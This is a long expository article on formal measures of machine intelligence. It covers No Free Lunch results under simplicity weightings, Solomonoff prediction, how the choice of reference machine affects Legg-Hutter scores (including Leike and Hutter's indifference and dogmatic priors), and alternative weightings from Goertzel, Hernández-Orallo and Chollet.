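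- Let $g$ have its 1 at a candidate that is hard to describe. With $n$ candidates there are $n$ needle functions. Programs of at most $\log_2 n - 1$ bits have a weight of at least $2/n$ each, and the total weight is at most 1, so there are at most $n/2$ of them. At least half of the needle functions therefore need a longer program, and $g$ can be any of these.

If $\log_2 n - 1$ is greater than $c_f$, then $f$ has a shorter program than $g$ and therefore more weight. Since $f$ and $g$ are reshufflings of each other, the weighting is not block-uniform, and some optimizer has an advantage under some performance measure.

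Suppose the candidates are all strings of 1,000 bits, and $f$ has a 200-bit program. Some needle function then needs a program of at least 999 bits, so $f$ gets at least $2^{799}$ times as much weight as that function. For a million candidates, the same argument works only if the program for $f$ is shorter than 19 bits.

An advantage under some performance measure might not be useful, so Everitt and colleagues also proved that a free lunch exists when performance is measured by the number of tries needed to find the best candidate. They construct two otherwise identical optimizers that begin by searching everything except the first candidate and a few hard-to-describe ones. If they have seen only 0s by then, one tries the first candidate next and the other tries a hard-to-describe one. When there are enough candidates, the first candidate is more likely to hold the maximum than the hard-to-describe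 one, so the optimizer that tries it sooner is faster on average.

This proves that a free lunch exists, but these two optimizers differ only after searching nearly the whole list without success, and then by at most one try.

### Why the average search stays long

Everitt and colleagues then asked how large the free lunch can be. They found that even under a weighting that favours simple problems, every optimizer's average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

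Their proof for computable optimizers uses an optimizer's own program to construct a problem on which it does badly. For any optimizer, a procedure can simulate it on every possible problem and output one on which it finds the best candidate last. A program for this bad problem consists of the procedure, the optimizer's program, and a fixed number of bits to combine them. Its length doesn't depend on the number of candidates $n$, so the bad problem always has at least some positive constant weight $c$. The optimizer needs $n$ tries on it, so its weighted average over all problems is at least $cn$ tries.

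This doesn't cover every optimizer, since the best one for the universal distribution can't be computed. For incomputable optimizers, Everitt and colleagues use needle functions, which are hard to search but can be described in about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. Each therefore has a weight of at least some constant divided by $n$, and since there are $n$ of them, together they have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however large $n$ is. When all needle positions count equally, every optimizer needs $(n+1)/2$ tries on average to find the needle, so the overall average grows in proportion to $n$.

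For example, if needle functions have a thousandth of the total weight, they add about 500 tries to every optimizer's average with a million candidates, and about 500,000 with a billion.

Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results, because the constants may be tiny. If an optimizer's program is 100 bits long, $c$ is around $2^{-100}$. With a million candidates, the guaranteed minimum number of tries is then less than $10^{-24}$, which is uninformative because every search takes at least one. Two optimizers can also differ greatly even if the average number of tries grows in proportion to $n$ for both. One might search a thousandth of the list on average, while the other searches half of it.

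The results still matter for very large problems despite the constants. If the candidates are strings of 4,000 bits, an average of at least $2^{-100}$ times the number of candidates is at least $2^{3900}$ tries, which no computer could make. But this average can be misleading, because an optimizer might find the best candidate quickly on problems with nearly all of the weight and still have a huge average if it fails on one problem with a weight of $2^{-100}$.

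The result about growth therefore depends heavily on grading by the number of tries. Everitt and colleagues note that their argument from the optimizer's own program fails when the worst possible grade does not grow with the problem's size. Legg and Hutter's measure caps the total reward at 1, so a rare failure can lower an agent's score by no more than the weight of the environment where it happens.

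### Larger gains in prediction

Simplicity is much more useful for predicting than for searching. A program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s gives a probability for each next digit. A standard way to score it is the *log loss*, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when the program gave probability $p$ to the digit that came next. A program that always gives each digit probability 1/2 loses 1 bit each time.

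Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a predictor that mixes the forecasts of all computable predictors, an approach that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Each predictor $i$ starts with a weight $w_i$, which rises or falls with its success. The mixture gives any sequence at least $w_i$ times the probability that predictor $i$ gives it. Taking logarithms, the total loss of the mixture exceeds that of predictor $i$ by at most

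$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

If we weight patterns by simplicity, a pattern with a 50-bit program has a weight of $2^{-50}$. On any sequence of any length, the mixture then loses at most 50 bits more than a predictor that knew the pattern from the start. Over a million binary digits, that is at most 0.00005 extra bits per digit, while fifty-fifty guessing loses one bit per digit.

Weighting by simplicity similarly helps with learning from labelled examples. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied how the universal distribution bears on the No Free Lunch theorems for supervised learning. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), they showed that a preference for simple labelings is enough to learn from simple data.

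Needle functions do much less harm to prediction than to optimization. Suppose 1,000 objects each have the label 0 or 1, and either all are 0 or exactly one, the needle, is 1. Suppose also that describing an exception takes 10 extra bits, so each of the 1,000 possible exceptions has 1/1,024 of the weight of the all-0 rule. After 500 labels of 0, the chance that the next object is the exception is 1 in 1,524. A learner that predicts 0 for the remaining 500 objects makes at most one mistake. But if there is a 1, an optimizer whose task is to find it needs about 250 more tries on average.

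Everitt and colleagues mention other differences between prediction and optimization. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not its forecast was right, but an optimizer sees only the values of the candidates it tries, so it has to choose between informative candidates and those likely to be best. A search also ends when the candidates run out, which gives an optimizer less time to use what it has learned than a predictor of an endless sequence has.

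The guarantee for prediction has limits too. Sterkenburg uses an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, and the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every digit. The construction resembles that of the bad problem for an optimizer. Solomonoff's mixture is exempt from this argument only because it is not computable, whereas needle functions slow down even uncomputable optimizers.

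*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents Solomonoff's method as general learning that assumes the environment has some structure, but not which type. Sterkenburg replies that a method that is reliable on every computable pattern is still not fully universal, because it assumes that a computable process generates the data. In this sense, learning is never free of assumptions, though this one is far weaker than those of most learning methods.

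### A test that a computer can run

Since no one can calculate $K$, a practical test needs a substitute. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from 1998, uses a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. People or programs taking the test have to continue sequences of letters. For example, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. But establishing this complexity for a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-test for testing only prediction, while an intelligent agent also has to act.

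Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating complexity. They draw random symbols until they have a complete program, let an agent interact with the environment it describes, and repeat this with thousands of programs. The probability of drawing a program falls with its length at the same rate as its weight would, so a simple average of the rewards already includes the weighting. Every program that describes an environment adds to its weight, not only the shortest.

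Legg and Veness's reference machine is BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller with eight instructions. These move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes one symbol that sets a reward between −100 and +100 and another that is the observation. They discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, never read, or never write. This in effect gives the discarded environments a weight of zero, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not do.

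One bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed. Each environment therefore has an equally likely twin with opposite rewards, so any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards averages zero, including one that acts at random. On this test, a chess program that uses only its observations would score the same as the random agent, although Legg and Hutter expected the random agent to score lower than any agent that isn't trying to fail.

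The table shows the agents that Legg and Veness tested, from the lowest score to the highest, in runs of 100,000 cycles.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | A more general version of Q(0) that also credits earlier actions for later rewards |
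| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation to AIXI |

Legg and Veness expected this order. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI loses its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the others stay in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per action consistently raised its score. Extending the history it used stopped helping after about eight steps, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

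The order of the agents did not change when Legg and Veness used tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or when they swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, but these are small changes to a single language. The agreement with expectations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents differ mostly in how much they can learn, and many reasonable weightings would put them in a similar order. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

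They also examined which environments received the most weight. Almost 40% of the accepted programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than 5 were not very interesting. By about 30 symbols, many environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

People's rank on such a scale is uncertain. Legg and Hutter suspected that a human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in input from the human senses. In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with randomly generated rules, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness think this is because simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

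## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

In Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language, which the reference machine defines. Legg and Hutter wanted an objective definition and an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which compares a person with a group. Whether they succeeded depends on how much the scores change when the reference machine changes.

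### The invariance theorem

A program for one universal machine can run on another if a translator precedes it. Suppose machine $U$ can run any program for machine $V$ after reading a translator of $c$ bits. Then for every object $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The translator is the same for every object, so $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. A second translator works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

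For any two fixed machines, the constant matters less as a sequence grows, because the difference in the sequence's complexity per digit approaches zero. But Sterkenburg notes that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference in its complexity "can be literally anything".

Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. On an ordinary machine, a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. But we can build another machine that prints this string if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as a program for the ordinary machine. The new machine is universal, and every other string needs at most one more bit than before. The random string now has a one-bit program, which gives it a weight of at least one half.

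### Two machines that reverse a ranking

A few extra bits can also change which agent scores higher. In the earlier game with two presses of a left or right button, Repeater always presses left, while Learner starts with left but changes buttons if the first press gives no reward. The first press never gives a reward in either of two environments, Stay and Switch. The second press gives a reward of 1 in Stay if it is on the same button as the first, and in Switch if it is on the other button. Repeater therefore gets 1 in Stay and 0 in Switch, and Learner gets the reverse.

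Suppose that on machine One the shortest program for Stay is 3 bits long and the shortest for Switch is 10 bits long. Machine Two is identical except that it swaps the programs for these two environments. Suppose also that all other environments together add 0.2 to each agent's score.

| | Machine One | Machine Two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Stay | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Weight of Switch | 0.001 | 0.125 |
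| Repeater's score | 0.325 | 0.201 |
| Learner's score | 0.201 | 0.325 |

Each environment's complexity differs by at most 7 bits between the two machines, so the invariance theorem holds with a small constant, but the ranking still reverses.

The invariance theorem limits how far a score can move. If no reward is negative and the translator between the machines takes $c$ bits, a score can fall by a factor of at most $2^c$. If the translator in the other direction takes $c'$ bits, the score can rise by a factor of at most $2^{c'}$. An agent is therefore certain to keep its lead if its score is more than $2^{c+c'}$ times its rival's. A score twice as high rules out a reversal only if the two translators together take no more than one bit. These bounds are worst cases, and many changes of machine will move scores much less.

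The constant is harmless in prediction because it adds only a few bits of loss over a whole sequence. In an intelligence score, it changes the weights on environments, and more data does not correct them.

### A universal weighting under which every agent ties

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied how badly the choice of machine can distort the score. They use a version of the measure in which each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less on a fixed schedule, and final scores lie between 0 and 1. A weighting is universal if it gives every environment that a computer can simulate a weight above zero. This requirement is weak, because one environment can still have almost all the weight.

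Their first construction is the *indifference prior*, a prior being a weighting chosen before any observations. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of a program as a mask and runs the rest on the old machine. At each step, it swaps the agent's action for the other one if the mask's bit for that step is 1, and otherwise passes the action on unchanged.

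All masks have the same length, so they all get the same weight. In the game with two presses, the masks are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Repeater presses left twice, and under the four masks this reaches the environment as left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Learner presses left then right, which reaches the environment as the same four sequences in a different order. Both agents therefore earn 1 under two of the four masks in Stay and two of the four in Switch.

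The same is true of every program and every lifetime $m$. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, so observations and rewards don't depend on the agent's choices. All policies therefore get the same score, as in the No Free Lunch theorem, even though the weighting gives every computable environment some weight. Each environment has the same weight as any copy that differs only in how it recodes the actions, much as a block-uniform weighting gives a problem and its reshufflings the same weight.

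The tie is exact only for the lifetime the machine was built for. With a longer lifetime, later actions reach the environment unchanged, so agents' scores can differ again. An approximate tie is possible even with an infinite lifetime. If each step counts half as much as the one before, all steps after the twentieth together have about a millionth of the total weight, so a 20-bit mask puts all scores within a millionth of each other.

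### A weighting that punishes disobedience

AIXI, the agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal weighting, also depends on a reference machine. Each machine has its own AIXI, which gets the highest possible score when the test uses that machine's weights. Leike and Hutter's second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose.

They start with a policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing left. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like the old mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows this policy. After the first departure, it pays nothing forever. If $\nu$ is this punishing environment and $\xi$ is the old mixture, the new mixture is

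$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. An agent that follows the policy can never learn whether the threat is real, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations until it disobeys. The punishing environment therefore keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the weight, however much the agent sees.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that share is 99%. An agent that disobeys can expect a score of at most 0.01 from then on, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something, even if the next one pays much more. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct digit. If the policy gets every third digit right, AIXI follows it and averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

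A pure predictor would recover from such a bad start, but AIXI sees only the results of its own actions. It learns to predict accurately what will happen if it continues as before, but it may never test its beliefs about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### From the top of the scale to the bottom

A dogmatic prior can also give AIXI an intelligence score close to the minimum. The lowest possible score under a given reference machine belongs to an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. No computer can run this agent exactly, but a program can store its first few thousand moves in a table. This program scores almost as badly, because later rewards count for very little. Leike and Hutter build a dogmatic prior around it. AIXI with this prior copies the program for as long as the rewards matter, so its score under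 the original machine is almost as low.

Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. AIXI has the highest score under every machine, and under one with a dogmatic prior for a given policy, it copies that policy, so the policy scores almost as high.

A simpler construction makes a particular AIXI fail. Suppose its first action is to press left. We define an environment that returns reward 0 forever if the agent first presses left, and reward 1 forever otherwise. We give this environment 99.9% of the weight and the old mixture the other 0.1%. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that first presses right scores at least 0.999. No agent scores in between, so the score depends mostly on the first action.

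Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any supposed improvement on it, they construct an environment that behaves the same for both until their actions differ, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the other a reward of 0 forever. So if two agents score differently in any environment, each does better than the other in at least one. A universal weighting can therefore rank either agent first by putting enough weight on an environment where that agent does better.

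### Allowing only machines with short translators

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural and look for a rule that would exclude them. One proposal, which they trace to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, is to accept a machine only if the reference machine can run its programs with a short translator. A stricter version also requires a short translator in the other direction. The table gives upper limits on the length of the translators for the two bad machines.

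| Machine | For the reference machine to run its programs | For it to run the reference machine's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | A description of the reference machine and of $m$, plus a constant | $m$ bits |
| Dogmatic prior | A description of the reference machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, rounded up |

The rule would exclude Müller's machine with the random string, because an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. It could also exclude a dogmatic prior for a very complicated policy. But "always press left" has a short description, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the machine with a dogmatic prior for that policy needs only 7 bits to imitate an ordinary one. A limit loose enough to accept two ordinary programming languages would probably accept that machine too.

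A stricter limit raises the question of which machine to start from. Requiring short translators in both directions tests whether two machines are close to each other, but it doesn't show which is more natural. Someone who started with the dogmatic machine would find the ordinary one at the same distance. Leike and Hutter admit that the rule only moves the choice to the reference machine.

Legg and Veness's tests suggest that small changes to one language may do little harm in practice, but that doesn't help us choose the language.

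### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a starting point. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the machine with the random string, which needs only one to imitate the ordinary machine. If machines imitated each other at random, we would expect to meet the ordinary one far more often.

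He turned this into a random walk. After reading one bit, a universal machine behaves on the rest of its input like some machine, often a different one. Each step of the walk chooses the bit by a coin toss and moves to that machine, skipping any choice that leads to a machine that isn't universal. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares could serve as weights for averaging over all machines, which would give each string a probability that didn't depend on any single machine.

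Müller proved that the shares do not settle down. He constructed a chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the chain is universal, since a run of 0s always leads out of it. But the chance of leaving is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is

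$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

A walk that reaches $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never coming back, so the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The shares do converge for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set switches to one chosen universal machine when it reads a certain string. The shares then depend on the arbitrary choice of that machine and string.

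Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If a set of machines has stable shares and we rename all outputs by a fixed rule, such as swapping 0 and 1, the renamed set has the same shares, so the method gives no reason to prefer either set. He compares this to describing a box of gas as a string, where one person may list the particles' positions first and another their speeds first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

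The theorems cover only Müller's method, and the wider conclusion relies on treating all renamings as equally acceptable. A critic could accept a renaming that lists speeds first but reject one that swaps a string of zeros with the results of a million coin tosses. This seems reasonable, but the critic then needs to measure how complicated a renaming is, and that requires a language.

Accepting all renamings doesn't work either. Müller showed that if a set of machines includes enough renamed versions of its members, infinitely many strings must have the same probability, which can only be zero. Legg and Hutter found the same problem with giving equal weight to infinitely many environments.

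### What makes a machine contrived

Leike and Hutter's indifference machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which they mention as a sign that it is unnatural. But long programs do not cause the tie. Adding 100 bits to every program of an ordinary machine divides all the weights by the same number and leaves every ranking unchanged.

A better sign that a machine is contrived is that it contains a lot of information that other machines lack, like Müller's million coin tosses. This test doesn't favour any particular environment, but it only detects machines with that much built-in information. Machines One and Two differ by a single swap, and each looks like a modified version of the other. Anyone who calls Two contrived has to explain why Stay should have the shorter program, which is a claim about how much Stay should count.

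The same is true of the dogmatic reference machine that favors doing nothing. It looks absurd because we don't believe that the world punishes every action forever. That belief may be well founded, but it concerns which environments deserve weight, which the measure was supposed to determine.

Sterkenburg makes a similar point about prediction. He writes that arguments for a natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", which are assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns to others. He also gives a mathematical reason. For sequences, the universal weightings produced by all the different machines are exactly those produced by mixing a very broad class of predictors with any computable positive weights. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights. Sterkenburg had already argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*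 (2016) that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as a specific assumption, in effect the one about computable processes that he identifies in Solomonoff's method.

Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because the predictors for different machines converge. Sterkenburg reports that this convergence is guaranteed for the ideal predictors, which no computer can run, but that two computable approximations may never agree. Defenders therefore can't use approximations to answer the objection that the method is uncomputable and also use convergence to answer the objection that it depends on the machine. Convergence also doesn't make an intelligence score less dependent on the machine, because the weights in the score stay fixed however long the agent learns.

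A different response is to give up weights and ask whether an agent eventually does well in every environment. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that deliberately explores. In every computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best available one shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine it uses. But the best available reward depends on the agent's situation, so an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap where no action gives any reward, since no agent could do better from there. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. And the standard applies only in the long run, so it can't rank agents after a fixed number of steps.

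Every reference machine still favours order in large enough optimization problems. Everitt and colleagues' proof of a free lunch compares a needle at the first candidate, which has a short program, with a needle at a candidate that is hard to describe. Changing the machine can lengthen the short program by at most the length of a translator. If the translator has 100 bits, the proof still works for a list of candidates $2^{100}$ times as long. For lists of ordinary length, which needle gets more weight can depend on the machine.

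## Weighting environments by how common or important they are

A simplicity score depends on the choice of reference machine, in effect a programming language, because each one gives environments different weights. Some researchers prefer to choose the weights openly. They say whose world the score is about and weight environments by how common or important they are in it. This gives up Legg and Hutter's hope of an absolute scale, but it lets people debate the weights directly.

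### Common cases and urgent cases

An environment can deserve a large weight because it occurs often or because success in it matters a lot, and these two criteria can lead to different weights. Suppose two programs answer calls to a clinic. Of every 100 callers, 98 have a cold and 2 are having a heart attack. Program A handles 95% of the colds and half of the heart attacks correctly. Program B handles 85% of the colds and all of the heart attacks correctly. Suppose also that handling a heart attack correctly matters 100 times as much as handling a cold correctly.

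| Weighting | Weight of colds | Weight of heart attacks | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.941 | 0.853 |
| Importance | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.504 | 0.999 |
| Frequency times importance | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.648 | 0.951 |

A is better if we weight environments by how common they are, but B is better if we weight them by importance. B is also better if we multiply the two weights, as long as a heart attack counts at least ten times as much as a cold.

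A clinic that has to install one of the programs should multiply frequency by importance, because the product measures how much good each program does for an average caller. Importance alone would give a huge weight to emergencies that the clinic never sees, such as smallpox. It is less clear that an intelligence score should follow the same rule, since we don't usually think a person becomes more intelligent when the stakes rise.

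The frequency of each kind of call depends on which phone line we count, so frequency is less objective than it looks. On an emergency line where 20 of every 100 callers are having a heart attack, B leads by 0.88 to 0.86 when we weight by frequency alone. Importance can't be counted, and a patient and an insurer might judge it very differently.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

Ben Goertzel, who has designed prototypes of general AI since the 1990s, kept the form of Legg and Hutter's score but left the weights open. The aim of Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, was a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which have some universality but also specialize in particular environments and goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the resulting measure, *pragmatic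 general intelligence*, as

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. $V$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect if it pursues the goal during the time interval $T$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length and 0 if not. For example, it makes no sense to judge a chess player after one move.

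Legg and Hutter's agent has to work out its goal from its rewards, whereas Goertzel's agent receives the goal as an input. This changes how the No Free Lunch theorem applies. If the goal is "press the left button", an agent that understands goals can earn the reward in any environment, so it beats an agent that doesn't, even when all environments count equally. But knowing the goal doesn't help an agent find the action that achieves it if every wiring has equal weight, as with the four unlabelled levers. To reward skill at finding out how the world works, $\nu$ has to give some wirings more weight than others.

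The time intervals also act as weights. $V$ adds up rewards instead of averaging them, and each reward is at most 1, so a goal that runs for 1,000 steps can contribute 1,000 times as much as a goal that takes one step. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the whole sum is finite.

The main objection is that the formula doesn't specify $\nu$ and $\gamma$. If we give all the weight to chess, Deep Blue counts as extremely intelligent, and if we weight by simplicity, we get something close to Legg and Hutter's measure. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) finds a pragmatic emphasis in Goertzel's version that Hutter's AIXI partly loses, but considers the two definitions fundamentally in agreement. That seems right, and it means that the weights determine almost all of the definition's content.

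Goertzel had already proposed one weighting, the "embodied communication prior", for agents that have bodies and deal with each other. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) presents it as a way to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". The 2010 paper also describes how to estimate an agent's score by observing it in a real environment. But if the weights come from the same observations, a chess computer that is only given chess positions will again score very highly.

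A second version of the measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides the reward for each task by the computing resources the agent spent on it. This is meant to favour agents that do the same work with less, but it also changes how much each task counts. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, and success takes 1 unit of resources in the first and 1,000 in the second. An agent that succeeds only in the first task scores 0.5, and one that succeeds in both scores 0.5005. An agent that spends a thousandth of a unit on a wild guess at the first task, and earns an average reward of 0.01, scores 5. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low resource use as a separate objective to balance against the others, which avoids this problem.

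Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, to separate general systems from narrow ones. We first work out what share of an agent's efficient score comes from each combination of environment, goal and interval. Breadth is the *entropy* of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{breadth} = -\sum_i s_i \log_2 s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share from combination $i$. An agent that earns everything in one place has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent that earns equally in eight places has 3 bits.

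Breadth alone is a poor guide to ability. Suppose one environment has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.1, and all tasks take the same resources. An agent that is perfect in both earns shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so its breadth is 0.47 bits. If it forgets most of what it knows about the common environment and earns only a ninth of the reward there, its shares become equal and its breadth rises to 1 bit. Goertzel says that breadth is largely independent of capability, so a tester would have to report both. He also doubts that any single number can capture intelligence as a whole, and treats skill at achieving goals as one measurable aspect of it.

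### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

A tester could generate the weights by simulated evolution instead of writing them by hand, as Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) propose in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*. They object that, on most reference machines, simplicity weights are close to zero for environments that contain other agents. They say that using those weights to evaluate intelligence might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They cite a 2007 comparison in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others.

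Their *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection, comes from the following procedure:

1. Draw an environment with room for $m$ agents, and then draw the agents. Simplicity sets the probabilities in both cases.
2. Let the agents act, and keep track of each agent's average reward $R$, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. At every step, each agent dies with probability $\delta(1-R)/2 + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small numbers. A new agent takes its place.
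4. At every step there is also a small probability $c$ that a new environment replaces the old one, while the agents stay.

If $q_i(\pi)$ is the probability of finding agent $\pi$ in the population after $i$ steps, the weight of an environment $\mu$ that contains agents $\pi_1$ to $\pi_m$ is

$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j)$$

where $p_E(\mu)$ is the simplicity weight of the environment without its agents.

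Hernández-Orallo and colleagues weight environments by frequency in an imagined world. On Earth, many species vastly outnumber humans although their individual members adapt poorly, so a count of real creatures would mostly reflect the problems of insects and bacteria. In the imagined world, all agents therefore have the same body, meaning the same possible actions and observations, so that only behaviour affects survival. Replacing the environment now and then keeps agents from specializing in one place.

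How strongly the procedure favours capable agents depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always gets the top reward then survives for 100 steps on average, and one that always gets the lowest survives for about 9. Suppose also that one agent in 1,000 is of the first kind, the rest are of the second, and no agent's reward depends on which other agents are present. If replacements are always drawn using the original simplicity weights, the top-reward agents settle at about 1% of the population. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a version in which replacements are drawn from the previous generation. In that version, the ratio of top-reward agents to the others grows by about 10% at each step, and they make up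 half of the population after about 70 steps.

In the full model, an agent's rewards do depend on the other agents, which is the point of the proposal. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors and nearly everyone always plays rock. A player who always plays paper beats them every round, while a cleverer player who needs a few rounds to spot the pattern wins slightly less often. Once the population consists of pattern-spotters, they learn to play scissors against the player who always plays paper, and that player loses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that a highly intelligent system may score below a less intelligent one when $i$ is low.

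Evolution alone can't get around the No Free Lunch theorem. If the environments in step 1 had rewards without any pattern, all agents would score the same and die at the same rate, and the makeup of the population would not change. The procedure works only because simplicity weights already favour environments in which behaviour makes a difference. Like those weights, it therefore depends on a reference machine, and it needs one for the environments and another for the agents.

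Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves raise serious objections to the Darwin–Wallace distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it starts from Kolmogorov complexity. It also comes in infinitely many versions, since someone has to choose $i$, $m$, $c$ and the rule for dying. They add in a footnote that some reference machine probably exists whose simplicity weights roughly match a given Darwin–Wallace distribution, but that finding this machine would be much the same task as defining the distribution.

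As a practical substitute, they suggest building the population through tests. Agents that do well at one level become part of the environments at the next, so the other agents become more capable and the test can continue past human ability. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took a first step towards this with the kind of test on which people had done no better than a simple learning program. In its environments, an agent moves between connected cells while two special agents, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards behind them. Good and Evil repeat fixed sequences of moves, so there was no intelligent opponent to outwit, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think this may help explain the disappointing human scores.

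They extended the test by adding more agents, including some that learn, which required new rules for sharing rewards. The environment favours competition if agents in the same cell split the reward, and cooperation if a team pools its rewards. A tester who decides that social skill should count must therefore also decide which social skill to measure.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

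François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks it is a mistake to try to avoid a human point of view when measuring intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he takes the No Free Lunch theorem to mean that an algorithm has to suit its target problems, and argues that the human mind is also suited to particular problems. For example, people find nearly the shortest route through a small set of cities, apparently by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

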